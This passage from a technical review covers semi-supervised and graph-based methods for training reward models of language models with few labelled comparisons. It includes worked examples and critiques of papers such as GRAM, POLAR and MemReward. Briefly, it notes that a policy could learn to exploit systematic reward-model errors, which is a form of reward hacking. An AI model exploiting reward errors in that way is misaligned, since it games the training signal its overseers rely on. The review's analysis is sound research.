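These runs used 400,000 comparisons for fine-tuning, which is far from a small labelled set. The first stage reused the same data without the labels, so it gave the model an extra task but apparently little or no extra text. The gain therefore doesn't show how much new unlabelled pairs would add. Wang and colleagues did vary the number of unlabelled pairs, and accuracy generally rose as the number increased, most steeply between zero and 200,000.

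A test on summarisation is closer to the situation of a developer with few labels. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 5,000 comparisons between summaries and varied only which 100,000 unranked pairs they used in the first stage. The pairs that matched the task most closely came from TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts.

| Unranked pairs in the first stage | Accuracy on summaries |
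|---|---|
| None (plain reward model) | 56.5% |
| General pairs, with summarisation filtered out | 67.4% |
| General pairs, including some summarisation | 71.6% |
| Pairs of summaries from TL;DR | 74.7% |

The three models with a first stage were trained on the same number of unranked pairs and the same comparisons, so the 7.3-point gap between the lowest and the highest must come from the content of the pairs, apart from any random variation between runs. The increase from 56.5% to 67.4% is harder to interpret, because Wang and colleagues say only that the plain reward model was trained on the task's own comparisons. If it was a scoring model, part of the increase could come from the change in design.

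They also took a GRAM that had already learned from general comparisons and fine-tuned it on 3,000 comparisons of summaries. It reached 75.6%, while a model trained on all 92,000 available comparisons reached 77.8%. The model that scored 74.7% in the table was only slightly behind GRAM, although it had seen no general comparisons. For a developer with a narrow task, a large set of unranked pairs from that task may be nearly as useful as a large set of labelled pairs from elsewhere.

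GRAM's advantage also carried over to policy training. PPO raised the policy's length-corrected win rate from 3.1% to 11.1% with GRAM as the reward model, and to 7.9% with a generative reward model that had label smoothing but no first stage. These win rates are based on GPT-4's judgments rather than human ones.

### Protecting the features a model already has

Pre-training a language model is already a first stage of learning from unlabelled text, but reward training can damage what the model learned there. The new layer that outputs the score starts with random weights, so its errors early in training feed back into the rest of the network and distort useful features.

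Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, try to prevent this by keeping the original layer that predicts words. Both output layers read the same hidden states, which are the network's internal features, and the developer trains them together:

total loss = (1 − α) × Bradley-Terry loss + α × text loss

The text loss penalises the model for losing its ability to generate text, so the hidden states have to remain good enough for both generating text and predicting rewards. A small weight α on this loss works best. The default is 0.01, and accuracy on new kinds of data was worse at both 0 and 0.1.

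Yang and colleagues derive the text loss from a game in which an adversarial policy looks for responses that the reward model overrates. Under some assumptions, the solution adds two terms to the reward loss, one of which raises the probability of the chosen responses. They then replace the policy with a separate output layer, which makes the loss less closely tied to the derivation. In their experiments, the term for the chosen responses worked best when there were few comparisons.

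By default, this method uses no unlabelled data. It takes its text from the comparisons and needs their labels to identify the chosen responses. Yang and colleagues also tested a version that takes its text from web pages, papers and books instead, in the same quantity as the comparisons. The next table gives the accuracy of reward models with 2 billion parameters on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness whose prompts differ from the training data.

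| Training method | 8,000 comparisons | 40,000 comparisons | 400,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen features, new output layers only | 68.8% | 68.6% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary reward training | 65.1% | 70.3% | 73.4% |
| Text loss on web text | not tested | 74.5% | 79.2% |
| Text loss on chosen responses | 71.9% | 78.7% | 79.8% |

With 8,000 comparisons, ordinary training did worse than keeping the features fixed, which fits the idea that ordinary training distorts them. With more comparisons, changing the features helped.

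Web text raised accuracy by 4.2 points at 40,000 comparisons, even though it contains no judgements and mostly no responses to prompts. It probably helped by keeping the model's existing features intact. The chosen responses gave twice that gain on this test, but on MT-Bench, a set of human judgements of chat responses, the two versions scored 72.9% and 73.0%, compared with 69.1% for ordinary training.

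The largest gain from the text loss on chosen responses came on RewardBench. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 40,000 comparisons went from 68.2% to 78.3%, which is higher than the 76.3% that ordinary training reached with ten times as many comparisons. Most of the increase came from the reasoning category, where accuracy rose from 57.9% to 82.5%. Label smoothing without the text loss raised accuracy in that category to 79.7%, so a large gain there may be weak evidence for the text loss itself.

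Wang and colleagues later used hidden-state regularisation as a baseline. On RewardBench, it raised an 8B scoring model's result from 74.1% to 77.4% but lowered a 3B model's from 72.8% to 71.2%.

### Learning to tell policies apart

Language models differ in style, knowledge and reliability, and a dataset can record which model wrote which text without human labelling. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this record as the training signal for a first stage called policy discriminative learning, or POLAR.

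The idea starts from a standard result about reinforcement learning. Developers usually penalise a policy for moving too far from its starting point, π_init, with a penalty of strength β. If π* is the policy that this process would ideally produce, the reward must satisfy

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_init(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

where y is a response and Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from every margin. A reward function therefore amounts to a description of how a desired policy differs from the initial one. Dou and colleagues conclude that a reward model should learn to measure differences between policies. What they train it to do is simpler than the formula, because it only has to recognise when two texts have the same author.

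They begin with the opening of a document, between 1 and 1,024 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). One policy writes two continuations, c₁ and c₂, and a different policy writes a third, d. The reward model takes the opening, a reference text and a candidate text, and returns a score for the candidate. With c₁ as the reference, the loss is

−log σ( r(x, c₁, c₂) − r(x, c₁, d) )

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with "written by the same model as the reference" in place of "preferred". The continuations came from 184 models, 78 of which were checkpoints from the training of a single model. A small share of the data used instructions instead of document openings.

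Knowing who wrote a response doesn't reveal whether people like it. Dou and colleagues point out that for any criterion that ranks responses, there is often an opposite one that reverses the ranking. In the two-feature example, the first stage can find the line along which responses vary, but only a comparison can show which end of it people prefer.

The second stage introduces human judgements. Annotators rank three responses to each of 150,000 prompts. The best response becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst. In the preference tests, the model likewise uses the top-ranked response as the reference and must rank the other two.

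After the first stage alone, a 1.8-billion-parameter POLAR model averaged 66.3% on these tests. A commercial embedding model, used to score each response by how close its embedding was to the reference's, averaged 65.5%. Training on the human rankings raised POLAR's average to 74.0%.

Dou and colleagues also trained reward models on the rankings without the first stage. They describe these as competitive on the preference tests, so training on unlabelled text seems to have made little difference to how the models ordered ordinary test pairs. A difference appeared when they used the reward models to train policies with PPO and compared the policies' average scores on 20 benchmarks.

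| 7B reward model used for PPO | Policy's average score |
|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 56.5 |
| Human rankings, no reference | 59.7 |
| Human rankings, with reference | 60.8 |
| First stage, human rankings and reference | 63.2 |

The first stage added 2.4 points here, and 3.2 points with the 1.8B reward model. This may be because PPO searches for responses with high scores and so reaches text unlike any in the preference tests. Errors on such text would harm the policy without affecting test accuracy.

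The need for a reference also limits the method. For PPO, Dou and colleagues had strong models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 write a reference for each of 1.25 million prompts. Much of the information about what makes a good answer could come from those models. But imitation alone doesn't explain the result, because fine-tuning the policy directly on the references left its average unchanged at 56.4.

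The scores also depend on how closely a response matches the reference's form. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", and the reference is a one-sentence answer. A different correct sentence scored −1.3, a correct answer that first spelled out the word scored −6.5, and wrong answers scored between −9.5 and −10.9. Both correct answers scored higher than the wrong ones, but the gap between the two correct answers (5.2 points) was larger than the gap between the spelled-out answer and the lowest-scoring wrong answer (4.4 points).

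### Search results without relevance labels

Search engines have a similar problem because they log huge numbers of queries and result lists, but few people judge the results. A query with an unlabelled list corresponds to a prompt with several unranked responses. *Pretrained deep models outperform GBDTs in Learning-To-Rank under label scarcity* (Hou, Thekumparampil and colleagues, 2023) tests whether pre-training on such lists helps when each result is a row of numerical features.

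Their method, SimCLR-Rank, makes two altered copies of each result by adding noise or setting some features to zero. A neural network learns to give the two copies similar embeddings that differ from those of other results for the same query. An earlier method, SimCLR, contrasts each result with everything else in the batch, so much of what the network learns is how to tell queries apart, which doesn't help rank the results of one query.

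Hou and colleagues also shuffled the results into random groups to check whether the grouping matters. They measured quality with NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant results are near the top. With labels for only 0.1% of queries, the true groups scored higher than the random ones on three public datasets (0.387 vs. 0.350, 0.584 vs. 0.580 and 0.561 vs. 0.548). Only the last difference is clearly larger than the variation between runs. Full SimCLR did about as well as SimCLR-Rank but took at least seven times as long.

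Ensembles of decision trees are the usual tool for this kind of data. With so few labels, they scored 0.280, 0.508 and 0.545 on the same datasets, well below the pre-trained networks on the first two. Networks without pre-training mostly did worse than trees when labels were scarce, so the advantage comes from pre-training.

Hou and colleagues also let the trees use unlabelled data through PCA (as in the two-feature example), pseudo-labels, or both. Even the best of these variants barely helped on one dataset (0.284), made no real difference on another (0.506) and did much worse on the third (0.466). Finding the directions of greatest variation is evidently not enough if those directions have little to do with relevance.

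The gains were smaller on the logs of a large online shop, where about 10% of tens of millions of queries had a purchase to use as a label. A network without pre-training beat the trees by 3.8%. SimCLR-Rank raised the advantage to 4.0%, and SimSiam, which only makes the representations of a result's two copies more similar, raised it to 5.6%. SimSiam had done worse than SimCLR-Rank on two of the three public datasets, so a developer can't easily tell in advance which pre-training task will suit the data.

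Another experiment tests the idea that labels only need to pick out a direction. On one of the public datasets, Hou and colleagues froze the pre-trained features and used the labels to fit a single linear layer, which scored 0.268 with SimSiam and 0.322 with SimCLR-Rank. When they used the labels to train the whole network, the scores rose to 0.394 and 0.396. Yang and colleagues' frozen reward models were likewise the weakest at 40,000 comparisons and above. In practice, pre-training gives a good starting point, and training on the comparisons reshapes the features as well as choosing a direction among them.

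### Unlabelled behaviour in robotics

In preference-based training of robots, a person compares short recordings of behaviour, called trajectories, and the reward model learns to score each step. The robot produces far more trajectories than anyone can compare. *Exploiting Unlabeled Data for Feedback Efficient Human Preference based Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2023) adds two losses that use the uncompared trajectories.

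The triplet loss takes one unlabelled trajectory and a pair that the person has compared. It pushes the unlabelled trajectory's predicted rewards towards those of the preferred trajectory and away from those of the rejected one, until the gap reaches a set size. This in effect assumes that the person would like every trajectory they haven't seen, which Verma and colleagues call optimistic. The assumption may be tolerable in their setting because the robot keeps learning to earn reward, so its later behaviour tends to be better than the early attempts that the person rejected. The equivalent for a language model would be to treat every response in a dataset as preferred.

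The other loss shapes the representation without assuming anything about preferences. It takes two states from the same trajectory, i steps and j steps from the start, and trains the reward model's embedding e so that

‖e(s_i) − e(s_j)‖² ≈ j − i

When the robot can get from one state to another in a few steps, the two states lie close together in the learned representation, and a judgement about one affects the score of the other. Text has no obvious counterpart to this distance.

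Verma and colleagues tested the losses on two simulated tasks, where a program that knew the true reward made the comparisons instead of a person. On a walking task with up to 1,000 comparisons, the standard method, PEBBLE, reached a return of about 400. With both losses, the return was close to that of a robot trained on the true reward, about 980. On a task of sweeping an object into a hole, their robot succeeded almost every time. Each loss alone also beat PEBBLE, so the gain doesn't depend entirely on the optimistic assumption. These results are weak evidence that the losses would help with human preferences about text, because they come from only two tasks and a judge that never makes mistakes.

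### Which methods could start from bare prompts

Most of these methods need responses as well as prompts.

| Method | Unlabelled data in the experiments | What a bare prompt lacks |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM (Wang and colleagues) | Prompts with two responses | Two responses |
| Hidden-state regularisation (Yang and colleagues) | Web text | Nothing |
| POLAR (Dou and colleagues) | Openings of documents, with three continuations | Responses from two policies |
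| SimCLR-Rank (Hou and colleagues) | Queries with lists of results | Several candidate responses |
| Triplet loss and state embedding (Verma and colleagues) | Robot trajectories | A complete response |

Only hidden-state regularisation could use prompts without responses, because its text loss works on any text. A developer could train the word-predicting layer on a log of user prompts while training the score on comparisons. This might help preserve or sharpen features for the topics users ask about. However, Yang and colleagues tested web text rather than prompts, and prompts alone would not train the model to represent differences between responses.

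For GRAM, Wang and colleagues note that a language model can write the two responses, which would make bare prompts usable. The choice of language model then matters a great deal. Suppose that the model in training writes the responses itself, sampling from its own probabilities. The average gradient of the imitation term is

Σ π(a | x) ∇ log π(a | x) = ∇ Σ π(a | x) = ∇ 1 = 0

where the sums run over all possible responses. On average, a model has nothing to learn from imitating its own samples, whatever the prompts are.

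The term for b has a related weakness if a single policy writes both responses independently. Once the model has learned how that policy tends to respond, reading a doesn't help it predict b, so it does best by ignoring a, which prepares it poorly for comparing the two. Pairs from existing preference datasets have less of this problem because they often mix responses from several models.

POLAR avoids both difficulties by training on the contrast between many different policies. Its document openings are the closest thing in these experiments to bare prompts, and they cost almost nothing. The continuations make up most of its 3.6 trillion pre-training tokens. For the 7B model, pre-training took 912 GPUs about 175 hours, or some 160,000 GPU-hours, not counting the compute used to generate the text. Fine-tuning on the human rankings took about 8 GPU-hours.

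## Spreading preferences between similar prompts and responses

A developer can also use existing embeddings to spread preferences from judged responses to unjudged ones. Manifold methods do this with a graph. Each node is a prompt with one response, edges join nodes with similar embeddings, and training penalises the reward model for giving joined nodes different scores. The penalty builds the manifold assumption into training, so a judgement about one prompt can affect the scores for similar prompts that no labeller has seen.

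### The graph penalty and the averaging rule

Write r_i for the score of node i and z_i for its embedding. A common choice for the weight of the edge between nodes i and j is

W_ij = exp(−‖z_i − z_j‖² / 2s²)

where s sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Many methods keep only the edges to each node's nearest neighbours. The loss is then

loss = −Σ log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + λ Σ W_ij (r_i − r_j)²

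where the first sum runs over the comparisons and the second over the edges. The first part is the Bradley-Terry loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty has a compact form. Let D be the diagonal matrix whose entry D_ii is the total weight of node i's edges. The graph Laplacian is L = D − W, and multiplying out gives

rᵀLr = Σ D_ii r_i² − 2 Σ W_ij r_i r_j = Σ W_ij (r_i − r_j)²

where the first sum runs over nodes and the other two over edges. If every node has the same score, the penalty is zero, so the graph can't create a preference without help. The comparisons push scores apart and the edges pass the difference on.

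An unjudged response j appears only in the penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to its score to zero gives

2λ Σ W_ij (r_j − r_i) = 0, so r_j = Σ W_ij r_i / Σ W_ij

Its best score is therefore the weighted average of its neighbours' scores, whatever the value of λ. This assumes that training can set each node's score freely. A reward model that computes scores from text will only approximate this average.

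An unjudged response's score is an average, so it can't exceed the score of the highest-scoring judged response it connects to, even if the unjudged response is much better than anything a labeller has seen. An unjudged response also needs a path to at least one judged response, because otherwise nothing determines its score.

Adding a quantity c(x) to every score for one prompt does not affect the Bradley-Terry loss, but it does affect the penalty because it changes the score differences across edges to other prompts. The reward model is therefore penalized for scoring all the responses to one prompt higher than all the responses to a similar prompt.

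### A worked example

Suppose that a labeller has compared responses a and b to one prompt and preferred a. To keep the arithmetic simple, fix their scores at +1 and −1. A second prompt has two responses, c and d, that nobody has compared. Response c has an edge of weight 0.9 to a and one of weight 0.6 to b, while d has weights of 0.6 and 0.9. The averaging rule gives

r_c = (0.9 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1)) / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.3 / 1.5 = +0.2

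and r_d = −0.2. The graph ranks c above d with a margin of 0.4, a fifth of the margin between the judged responses.

With the actual Bradley-Terry loss, the judged scores would also change, settling at about +0.69 and −0.69 when λ = 0.1. That margin of 1.39 means a has an 80% chance of winning. Even when the similarities are correct, a preference weakens quickly as it spreads. The unjudged pair's margin is still one-fifth as large, at 0.28, so c has a 57% chance of winning.

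Now add an edge of weight 1 between c and d, since two answers to the same question usually resemble each other. Each score then depends on the other:

r_c = (0.3 + r_d) / 2.5 and r_d = (−0.3 + r_c) / 2.5

By symmetry r_d = −r_c, so r_c = 0.3 / 3.5 = 0.086, and the margin falls from 0.4 to about 0.17. With an edge of weight 10, the margin would be 0.03. The edge never reverses this ordering, but it works against a reward model's purpose, which is to tell responses to the same prompt apart. A developer can avoid this by leaving out edges between responses to the same prompt.

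The ordering depends on the ratio of the weights rather than their size. If d had weights of 0.8 to a and 0.4 to b, it would score 0.4 / 1.2 = 0.33 and move above c, even though c is more similar to the preferred response.

### What a bare prompt adds to the graph

A prompt without a response can also have a node, and the averaging rule will give it a score, but that score can't be used to rank responses.

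The extra node can even weaken existing orderings. If we add a bare prompt to the example without the edge between c and d, and connect it to all four responses with edges of weight 1, its score is 0 by symmetry. Response c then scores 0.3 / 2.5 = 0.12 and d scores −0.12, so the margin between them falls from 0.4 to 0.24.

Bare prompts are more useful if the graph carries preferences between prompts rather than scores. Suppose that a response's score is its length multiplied by a weight w(x) that depends on the prompt, and that the penalty keeps w similar for similar prompts. A judged chat prompt has w = +1 because people preferred the longer response, and a judged coding prompt has w = −1. A new prompt has an edge of weight 0.1 to each, so its own w is 0 and its responses tie. Now add a bare prompt with edges of weight 0.8 to both the new prompt and the coding prompt. The two averages are

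w_new = 0.8 × w_bare and w_bare = (−1 + w_new) / 2

which gives w_new = −0.67. The reward model now ranks the shorter response first, and a prompt without responses made the difference by showing that the new prompt belongs with coding. This is the benefit that the manifold assumption promises, and it depends on preferences about length really being shared across that chain of prompts. The experiments below spread scores or rewards instead, so they don't test it.

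### From label propagation to ranking

Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty, in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, used the averaging rule to classify digits and text. The rule sets the value at each unlabelled node to the average of its neighbours' values, and a function with this property is called harmonic. They derived the rule from a Gaussian random field, a probability distribution in which sets of scores with a smaller graph penalty are more likely. The unlabelled texts therefore help determine the prior on the scores. This prior links inputs to labels, and Liang and colleagues showed that unlabelled data matters only when there is such a link.

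Label propagation finds the same values iteratively. Zhu (2005) connects it to these harmonic functions in his thesis. Every unlabelled node starts at some value and repeatedly takes the average of its neighbours' values, while the labelled nodes stay fixed. In the example with the edge between c and d, if the unlabelled nodes start at zero, r_c goes to 0.12, then 0.072, then 0.091, and settles at 0.086.

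Label propagation scores only the nodes in the graph, but a reward model must also score the new responses that the policy keeps generating. *Manifold Regularization* (Belkin, Niyogi and Sindhwani, 2006) adds the smoothness penalty to the training of an ordinary learner, which can then score any input. The loss has one term for fitting the labels, one that keeps the function simple and one that keeps it smooth where the data lie. Some of the earlier graph methods are special cases of this approach, as are standard supervised methods such as support vector machines.

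Those methods start from labels on single items. *Ranking on Graph Data* (Agarwal, 2006) instead learns a ranking of all the items in the graph from examples that each place one item above another. A patent on the algorithm, *Learning algorithm for ranking on graph data*, describes an objective with an error term for misordered examples and a penalty based on the Laplacian. Each example can have its own weight in the error term. With the Bradley-Terry loss as the error term, this objective is the loss given above. *Learning to Rank on Graphs* (Agarwal, 2010) reports benefits on ranking tasks in biology and chemistry, where all the items belong to one list. In reward modelling, however, people compare only responses to the same prompt, so the comparisons give no direct information about how scores relate across prompts.

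The choice of Laplacian also affects the scores. A standard variant divides each score by the square root of its node's total edge weight before comparing it with its neighbours' scores. If one response has a total weight of 4 and its neighbour has 1, the penalty is smallest when the first score is twice the second. A response in a common style would therefore get a more extreme score because many others resemble it. In *Learning on Graph with Laplacian Regularization*, Ando and Zhang (2006) used theoretical bounds to identify a limitation of this normalisation, and their remedy improved classification in experiments.

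*Manifold Regularization and Semi-supervised Learning* (Niyogi, 2013) describes a class of problems on which no supervised learner can learn effectively, while a learner that discovers the manifold from unlabelled examples needs relatively few labels. The labels in these problems follow the manifold by construction, but whether human preferences follow the geometry of text embeddings is an empirical question.

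### MemReward: a graph of queries, reasoning and answers

In *MemReward*, the most direct recent test with language models, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) train a policy by reinforcement learning when only 20% of the training queries have a known answer to check responses against. For the other 80%, which are close to bare prompts, the policy writes responses and a graph neural network (which combines each node's features with those of its neighbours) predicts which are correct.

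The graph has a node for each query, each piece of reasoning and each final answer. A general-purpose sentence encoder turns the texts into embeddings, and each query is linked to the seven queries with the most similar embeddings. Each reasoning node connects only to its own query and answer, so responses to different queries have no direct edges.

Luo, Feng and colleagues build the graph from the labelled queries and the initial policy's responses to them, and train the network to predict whether each response is correct. The network stays fixed during policy training. They attach each unlabelled query to the graph, and the network predicts a reward of 1 or 0 for each of the policy's eight responses. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), reinforces the responses that score above the average of the eight.

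The paper describes this as propagating rewards, but it differs from label propagation. The network passes text features along the edges and uses the labels only as training targets. More importantly, the unlabelled queries aren't used to train the network, so they can't change how it ranks responses. They only give the policy more queries to train on.

The table shows average scores for a policy with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on ten benchmarks in mathematics, question answering and code.

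| Source of rewards for the unlabelled 80% | Average score |
|---|---|
| The policy's own confidence (self-training) | 72.55 |
| None (labelled 20% only) | 75.67 |
| Language model fine-tuned as a classifier | 75.72 |
| Vote among the nearest labelled queries | 75.97 |
| Fixed label propagation | 75.97 |
| MemReward's learned graph | 77.02 |
| Known answers for everything | 79.12 |

Training on the labelled fifth alone reaches 95.6% of the fully labelled score, and MemReward reaches 97.3%, the paper's headline figure. MemReward recovers 1.35 of the 3.45 points between partial and full labels, or 39%, while label propagation recovers 9%. Of the 3,329 test questions, MemReward got 246 right that the labelled-only policy got wrong, and the reverse was true of 201.

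The 1.35-point gain is statistically significant over six random seeds (p < 0.05 in a paired test). The tests don't cover label propagation, whose gain of 0.30 points is less than half the standard deviation between runs.

Label propagation probably failed here because of the bare-prompt problem. The responses to a new query connect to the rest of the graph only through that query, so fixed averaging gives all eight of them the query's own value. With no difference between their rewards, GRPO learns almost nothing from that query. If the baseline works as the paper describes, this failure is expected, and the vote among nearest queries has the same defect. MemReward avoids it because its network also takes each response's reasoning and answer as input. Its 1.05-point advantage over label propagation therefore doesn't show that learned similarities beat fixed ones. A fairer baseline would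 have edges between responses.

Luo, Feng and colleagues also trained a plain neural network whose only input is the query's embedding. On three datasets that had contributed no labels, it scored 63.85, slightly below the 64.44 from training on the labelled fifth alone. MemReward scored 66.96, and training with full labels scored 67.19.

A transfer test provides better evidence for the graph by comparing MemReward's network with one that has the same input features but no edges. After training on question-answering labels alone, the graph network predicted correctness on mathematics with 84.4% accuracy, against 71.4% without edges. When trained on mathematics and tested on question answering, the networks scored 82.5% with edges and 75.1% without. The edges evidently carry useful information about correctness from one subject to another.

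### How much of MemReward's gain comes from the predicted rewards

High accuracy is less impressive when most responses have the same label. On the validation set, the graph network had 86.1% accuracy, 71.7% precision and 70.4% recall. These figures imply that only about 24% of the responses were correct, so always answering "incorrect" would have been about 76% accurate. On the test set, the graph network reached 83.8% accuracy and the vote among nearest queries reached 77.5%. If the test set has a similar mix of labels, the vote was hardly better than always answering "incorrect".

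On the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MemReward scored 68.10, compared with 62.72 using only the labelled fifth of the data and 70.47 using full labels. In a noise experiment that raises a larger doubt, Luo, Feng and colleagues then flipped each predicted reward at random with a given probability.

| Share of predicted rewards flipped | Average score (1.5B) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 68.10 |
| 30% | 67.38 |
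| 50% | 67.09 |
| 70% | 58.10 |
| 90% | 47.10 |

They interpret this as robustness, and attribute it to the accurate labels on the other 20% of queries and to GRPO's averaging over eight responses. But a reward that flips half the time is random and contains no information about the response. The policy trained with random rewards on the remaining 80% of queries still scored 4.37 points more than the one trained on the labelled 20% alone, so about four fifths of the gain on this model doesn't seem to depend on correct predictions.

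Repetition could be part of the explanation. The settings specify 410 steps of 128 queries. If every run used all of them, the labelled-only policy went through its 1,108 queries about 47 times, while MemReward went through its 5,546 about 9 times. Repeating a small set that often may do harm, and any method that adds queries would reduce it. A control with coin-toss rewards on the 3B model would show whether its smaller gain has the same source.

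### The test on human preferences

All of these results are for tasks whose answers can be checked. A mathematics answer is right or wrong for everyone, and similar problems tend to be similarly hard for the same policy, which helps a graph of queries predict success. People's preferences between two acceptable answers lack both properties. *MemReward* contains one experiment with human preferences, which is the closest to reward modelling.

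Luo, Feng and colleagues took 1,500 conversations, excluding ties, from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare responses from two models. The policy reads both responses and answers "A" or "B", so it acts as a pairwise reward model, and it earns a reward for matching the user's choice. They trained on 750 conversations, using the user's choice for 150 of them (20%) and treating the rest as unranked pairs. On 450 test conversations, the policy agreed with users 57.33% of the time when trained on only the labelled conversations, 59.00% with MemReward and 63.00% with all 750 labels.

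The gain of 1.67 points amounts to seven or eight of the 450 test conversations. Sampling alone gives each score a standard error of about 2.3 points, and the paper's significance tests don't cover this experiment. The result is in the right direction but too small to establish that the graph improved the ordering. Even full supervision gained only 5.67 points, so the experiment had little room to show an effect.

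It is also unclear what the graph could usefully pass from one conversation to another here. Knowing that "A" was the right choice in a similar conversation doesn't help, because the order of the responses is arbitrary. The useful information would have to be in the reasoning, for example in signs that the policy had found a factual error.

In another test, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged whether answers to tricky factual questions were both truthful and informative. The policy's score rose from 36.73% to 39.59% with MemReward and to 44.90% with full labels. MemReward therefore achieved about a third of the gain from full labels, as it did with the human preferences.

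The paper's appendix lists two main limitations. The sentence encoder was never trained to place responses of similar quality together, and the experiments don't cover systematic errors that a policy could learn to exploit. Random flips are a milder test than systematic errors because a policy can't learn to exploit them.

### Learning which similarities matter

The sentence encoder in MemReward is fixed. Qu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Transductive Reward Inference on Graph*, learn the similarity measure itself, in a robotics setting where a dataset records many actions but rewards for only a few of them. ("Transductive" means that the method infers labels for a particular set of unlabelled examples, as label propagation does.)

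Each node in their graph is a state of the robot together with the action it took. They split the state and action into parts, such as joint angles and speed, and measure the distance between two nodes separately for each part. A learned function combines these distances into an edge weight. To train it, they predict each labelled node's reward from the weighted average of the other labelled nodes and adjust the function to reduce the error. The unlabelled nodes then get their rewards from the averaging rule. With weights that sum to one for each node, the solution is

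r_U = (I − W_UU)⁻¹ W_UL r_L

where r_L and r_U are the labelled and unlabelled rewards, W_UL holds the weights from unlabelled to labelled nodes, and W_UU holds those among unlabelled nodes.

Policies trained on these rewards beat three alternatives on all but five of more than 40 simulated manipulation tasks. Two of the alternatives start by giving unlabelled actions a reward of zero, and the third doesn't use rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the graph. A reward model fitted only to the labelled actions would have been a more useful baseline.

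The choice of similarity measure had a large effect. When Qu and colleagues treated the whole state as one part and the whole action as another, the return fell from 4,532 to 1,034 on a hammering task, from 950 to 262 on a walking task, and from 359 to 26 on a humanoid running task. Distance between complete states was evidently a poor guide to reward, even though their parts contained the right information.

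The labels in these experiments were true numerical rewards, which human comparisons don't provide. A developer could adapt the idea by choosing the edge weights that best predict held-out comparisons from the rest. With few comparisons, though, a flexible similarity function could overfit.

### Smoothing scores within one prompt

Li, Fu and Guo (2026), in *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, apply the Laplacian to the responses to a single prompt. Their method, GraphAE, changes the scores that the policy learns from and leaves the reward model as it is. The policy writes eight responses to a prompt. A finished reward model scores them and also supplies its hidden state for each one, the vector from which its last layer computes the score. GraphAE links responses with similar hidden states and looks for new scores x that stay close to the original scores r but vary little across edges:

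minimise ‖x − r‖² + λ xᵀLx, which gives x = (I + λL)⁻¹ r

Unlike an unjudged node in label propagation, each response keeps part of its own score. With only two responses, smoothing shrinks the margin between their scores but never reverses it. A third response can change the ordering. For example, if responses a, b and c score 1.0, 0.8 and 3.0, b and c share an edge of weight 1, and λ = 1, smoothing raises b to 1.53 and lowers c to 2.27. Because a stays at 1.0, b overtakes it. On 120 groups of responses, GraphAE changed the order of 6.25% of pairs on average.

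Li and colleagues trained policies on prompts from UltraFeedback. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GRPO, GraphAE raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 51.5% to 57.8%. It also raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 36.3% to 42.9%. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the gain on AlpacaEval was 2.7 points. GPT-4 models judged the responses on both benchmarks, and nobody checked the reordered pairs against human judgements.

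As a control, they pulled every score towards the group's average by the same proportion, which raised the length-corrected win rate by at most 0.1 points. But GRPO as they define it subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, so uniform shrinking should cancel out and leave training unchanged, and the control can't rule out much. Four strengths of shrinking gave win rates from 34.5% to 36.4%, and this spread of almost two points gives a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. The gain on Qwen is well above that spread, but the gain on Llama is not far above it.

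In ablations, edges based on the original scores did about as well as no graph. Edges based on the policy's hidden states helped somewhat, and those based on the reward model's hidden states helped most. Shuffling the hidden states among the responses made results worse than those of plain GRPO, which uses no graph.

GraphAE needs no labels for its prompts, and it uses each prompt's responses to reorder them. But it carries nothing over from one prompt to the next, and it does not change how the reward model scores responses. The method relies on information that the reward model already has but its final layer discards.

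### Similar topic or similar quality

The main weakness of all these methods is that embeddings may place texts together because they share a topic rather than because they are equally good. A small model of the geometry shows how this harms the ordering. Suppose that the judged responses a and b differ only in quality, with a at +δ and b at −δ along a quality dimension. An unjudged response c to another prompt also has quality +δ and lies at a distance t from both in topic. With the weights defined above and fixed scores of +1 and −1, c's score is

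r_c = (W_ca − W_cb) / (W_ca + W_cb) = tanh(δ² / s²)

The topic distance t cancels because it weakens both edges by the same factor. But s has to be large enough for edges to reach other prompts, so a large spread of topics requires a large s. The score of c is 0.2 when δ is 0.45 times s, as in the worked example, but only 0.01 when δ is 0.1 times s.

At that size, almost any irrelevant difference can decide the ordering. Suppose that a is also at +h along a formatting dimension, while b and c are at −h. The score of c becomes tanh((δ² − h²) / s²), which is negative if formatting varies more than quality. The graph then ranks c low, even though it is a good response, because its formatting matches b's.

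The experiments that test this support it. In the robotics tasks, undivided distances gave much worse results than learned ones, and GraphAE's gains shrank when the edges came from the policy rather than the reward model. Li and colleagues also measured how strongly distance between hidden states correlated with difference in score for three reward models. The correlations were 0.87, 0.86 and 0.71, and the gains on Arena-Hard were 6.3, 5.8 and 2.9 points respectively. For MemReward, the seven nearest queries shared the same label about 80% of the time. This shows that similar problems are similarly hard for the policy, which helps to predict a query's average score but not to rank two responses to it.

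The reward model's own hidden states are least reliable for judging similarity when comparisons are few. Li and colleagues used ready-made reward models, and they note that the method may work less well if the hidden states contain little information about preferences. A reward model trained on a few hundred comparisons may have learned to rely on response length, in which case its hidden states will group long responses together and smoothing will spread the same mistake.

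Another option is to make each node a pair of responses to one prompt, with the margin as its value and the difference between the two embeddings as its position. Subtracting the embeddings removes what the two responses have in common, including most of the topic, so the shared content doesn't affect the distances between nodes. In the small model above, the pair (a, b) would have the same position as any pair with the same difference in quality, however far apart their topics are. Differences in formatting would remain, so the developer would still need some comparisons in which the better response has the worse formatting.

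## Moving uncertain preferences away from ties

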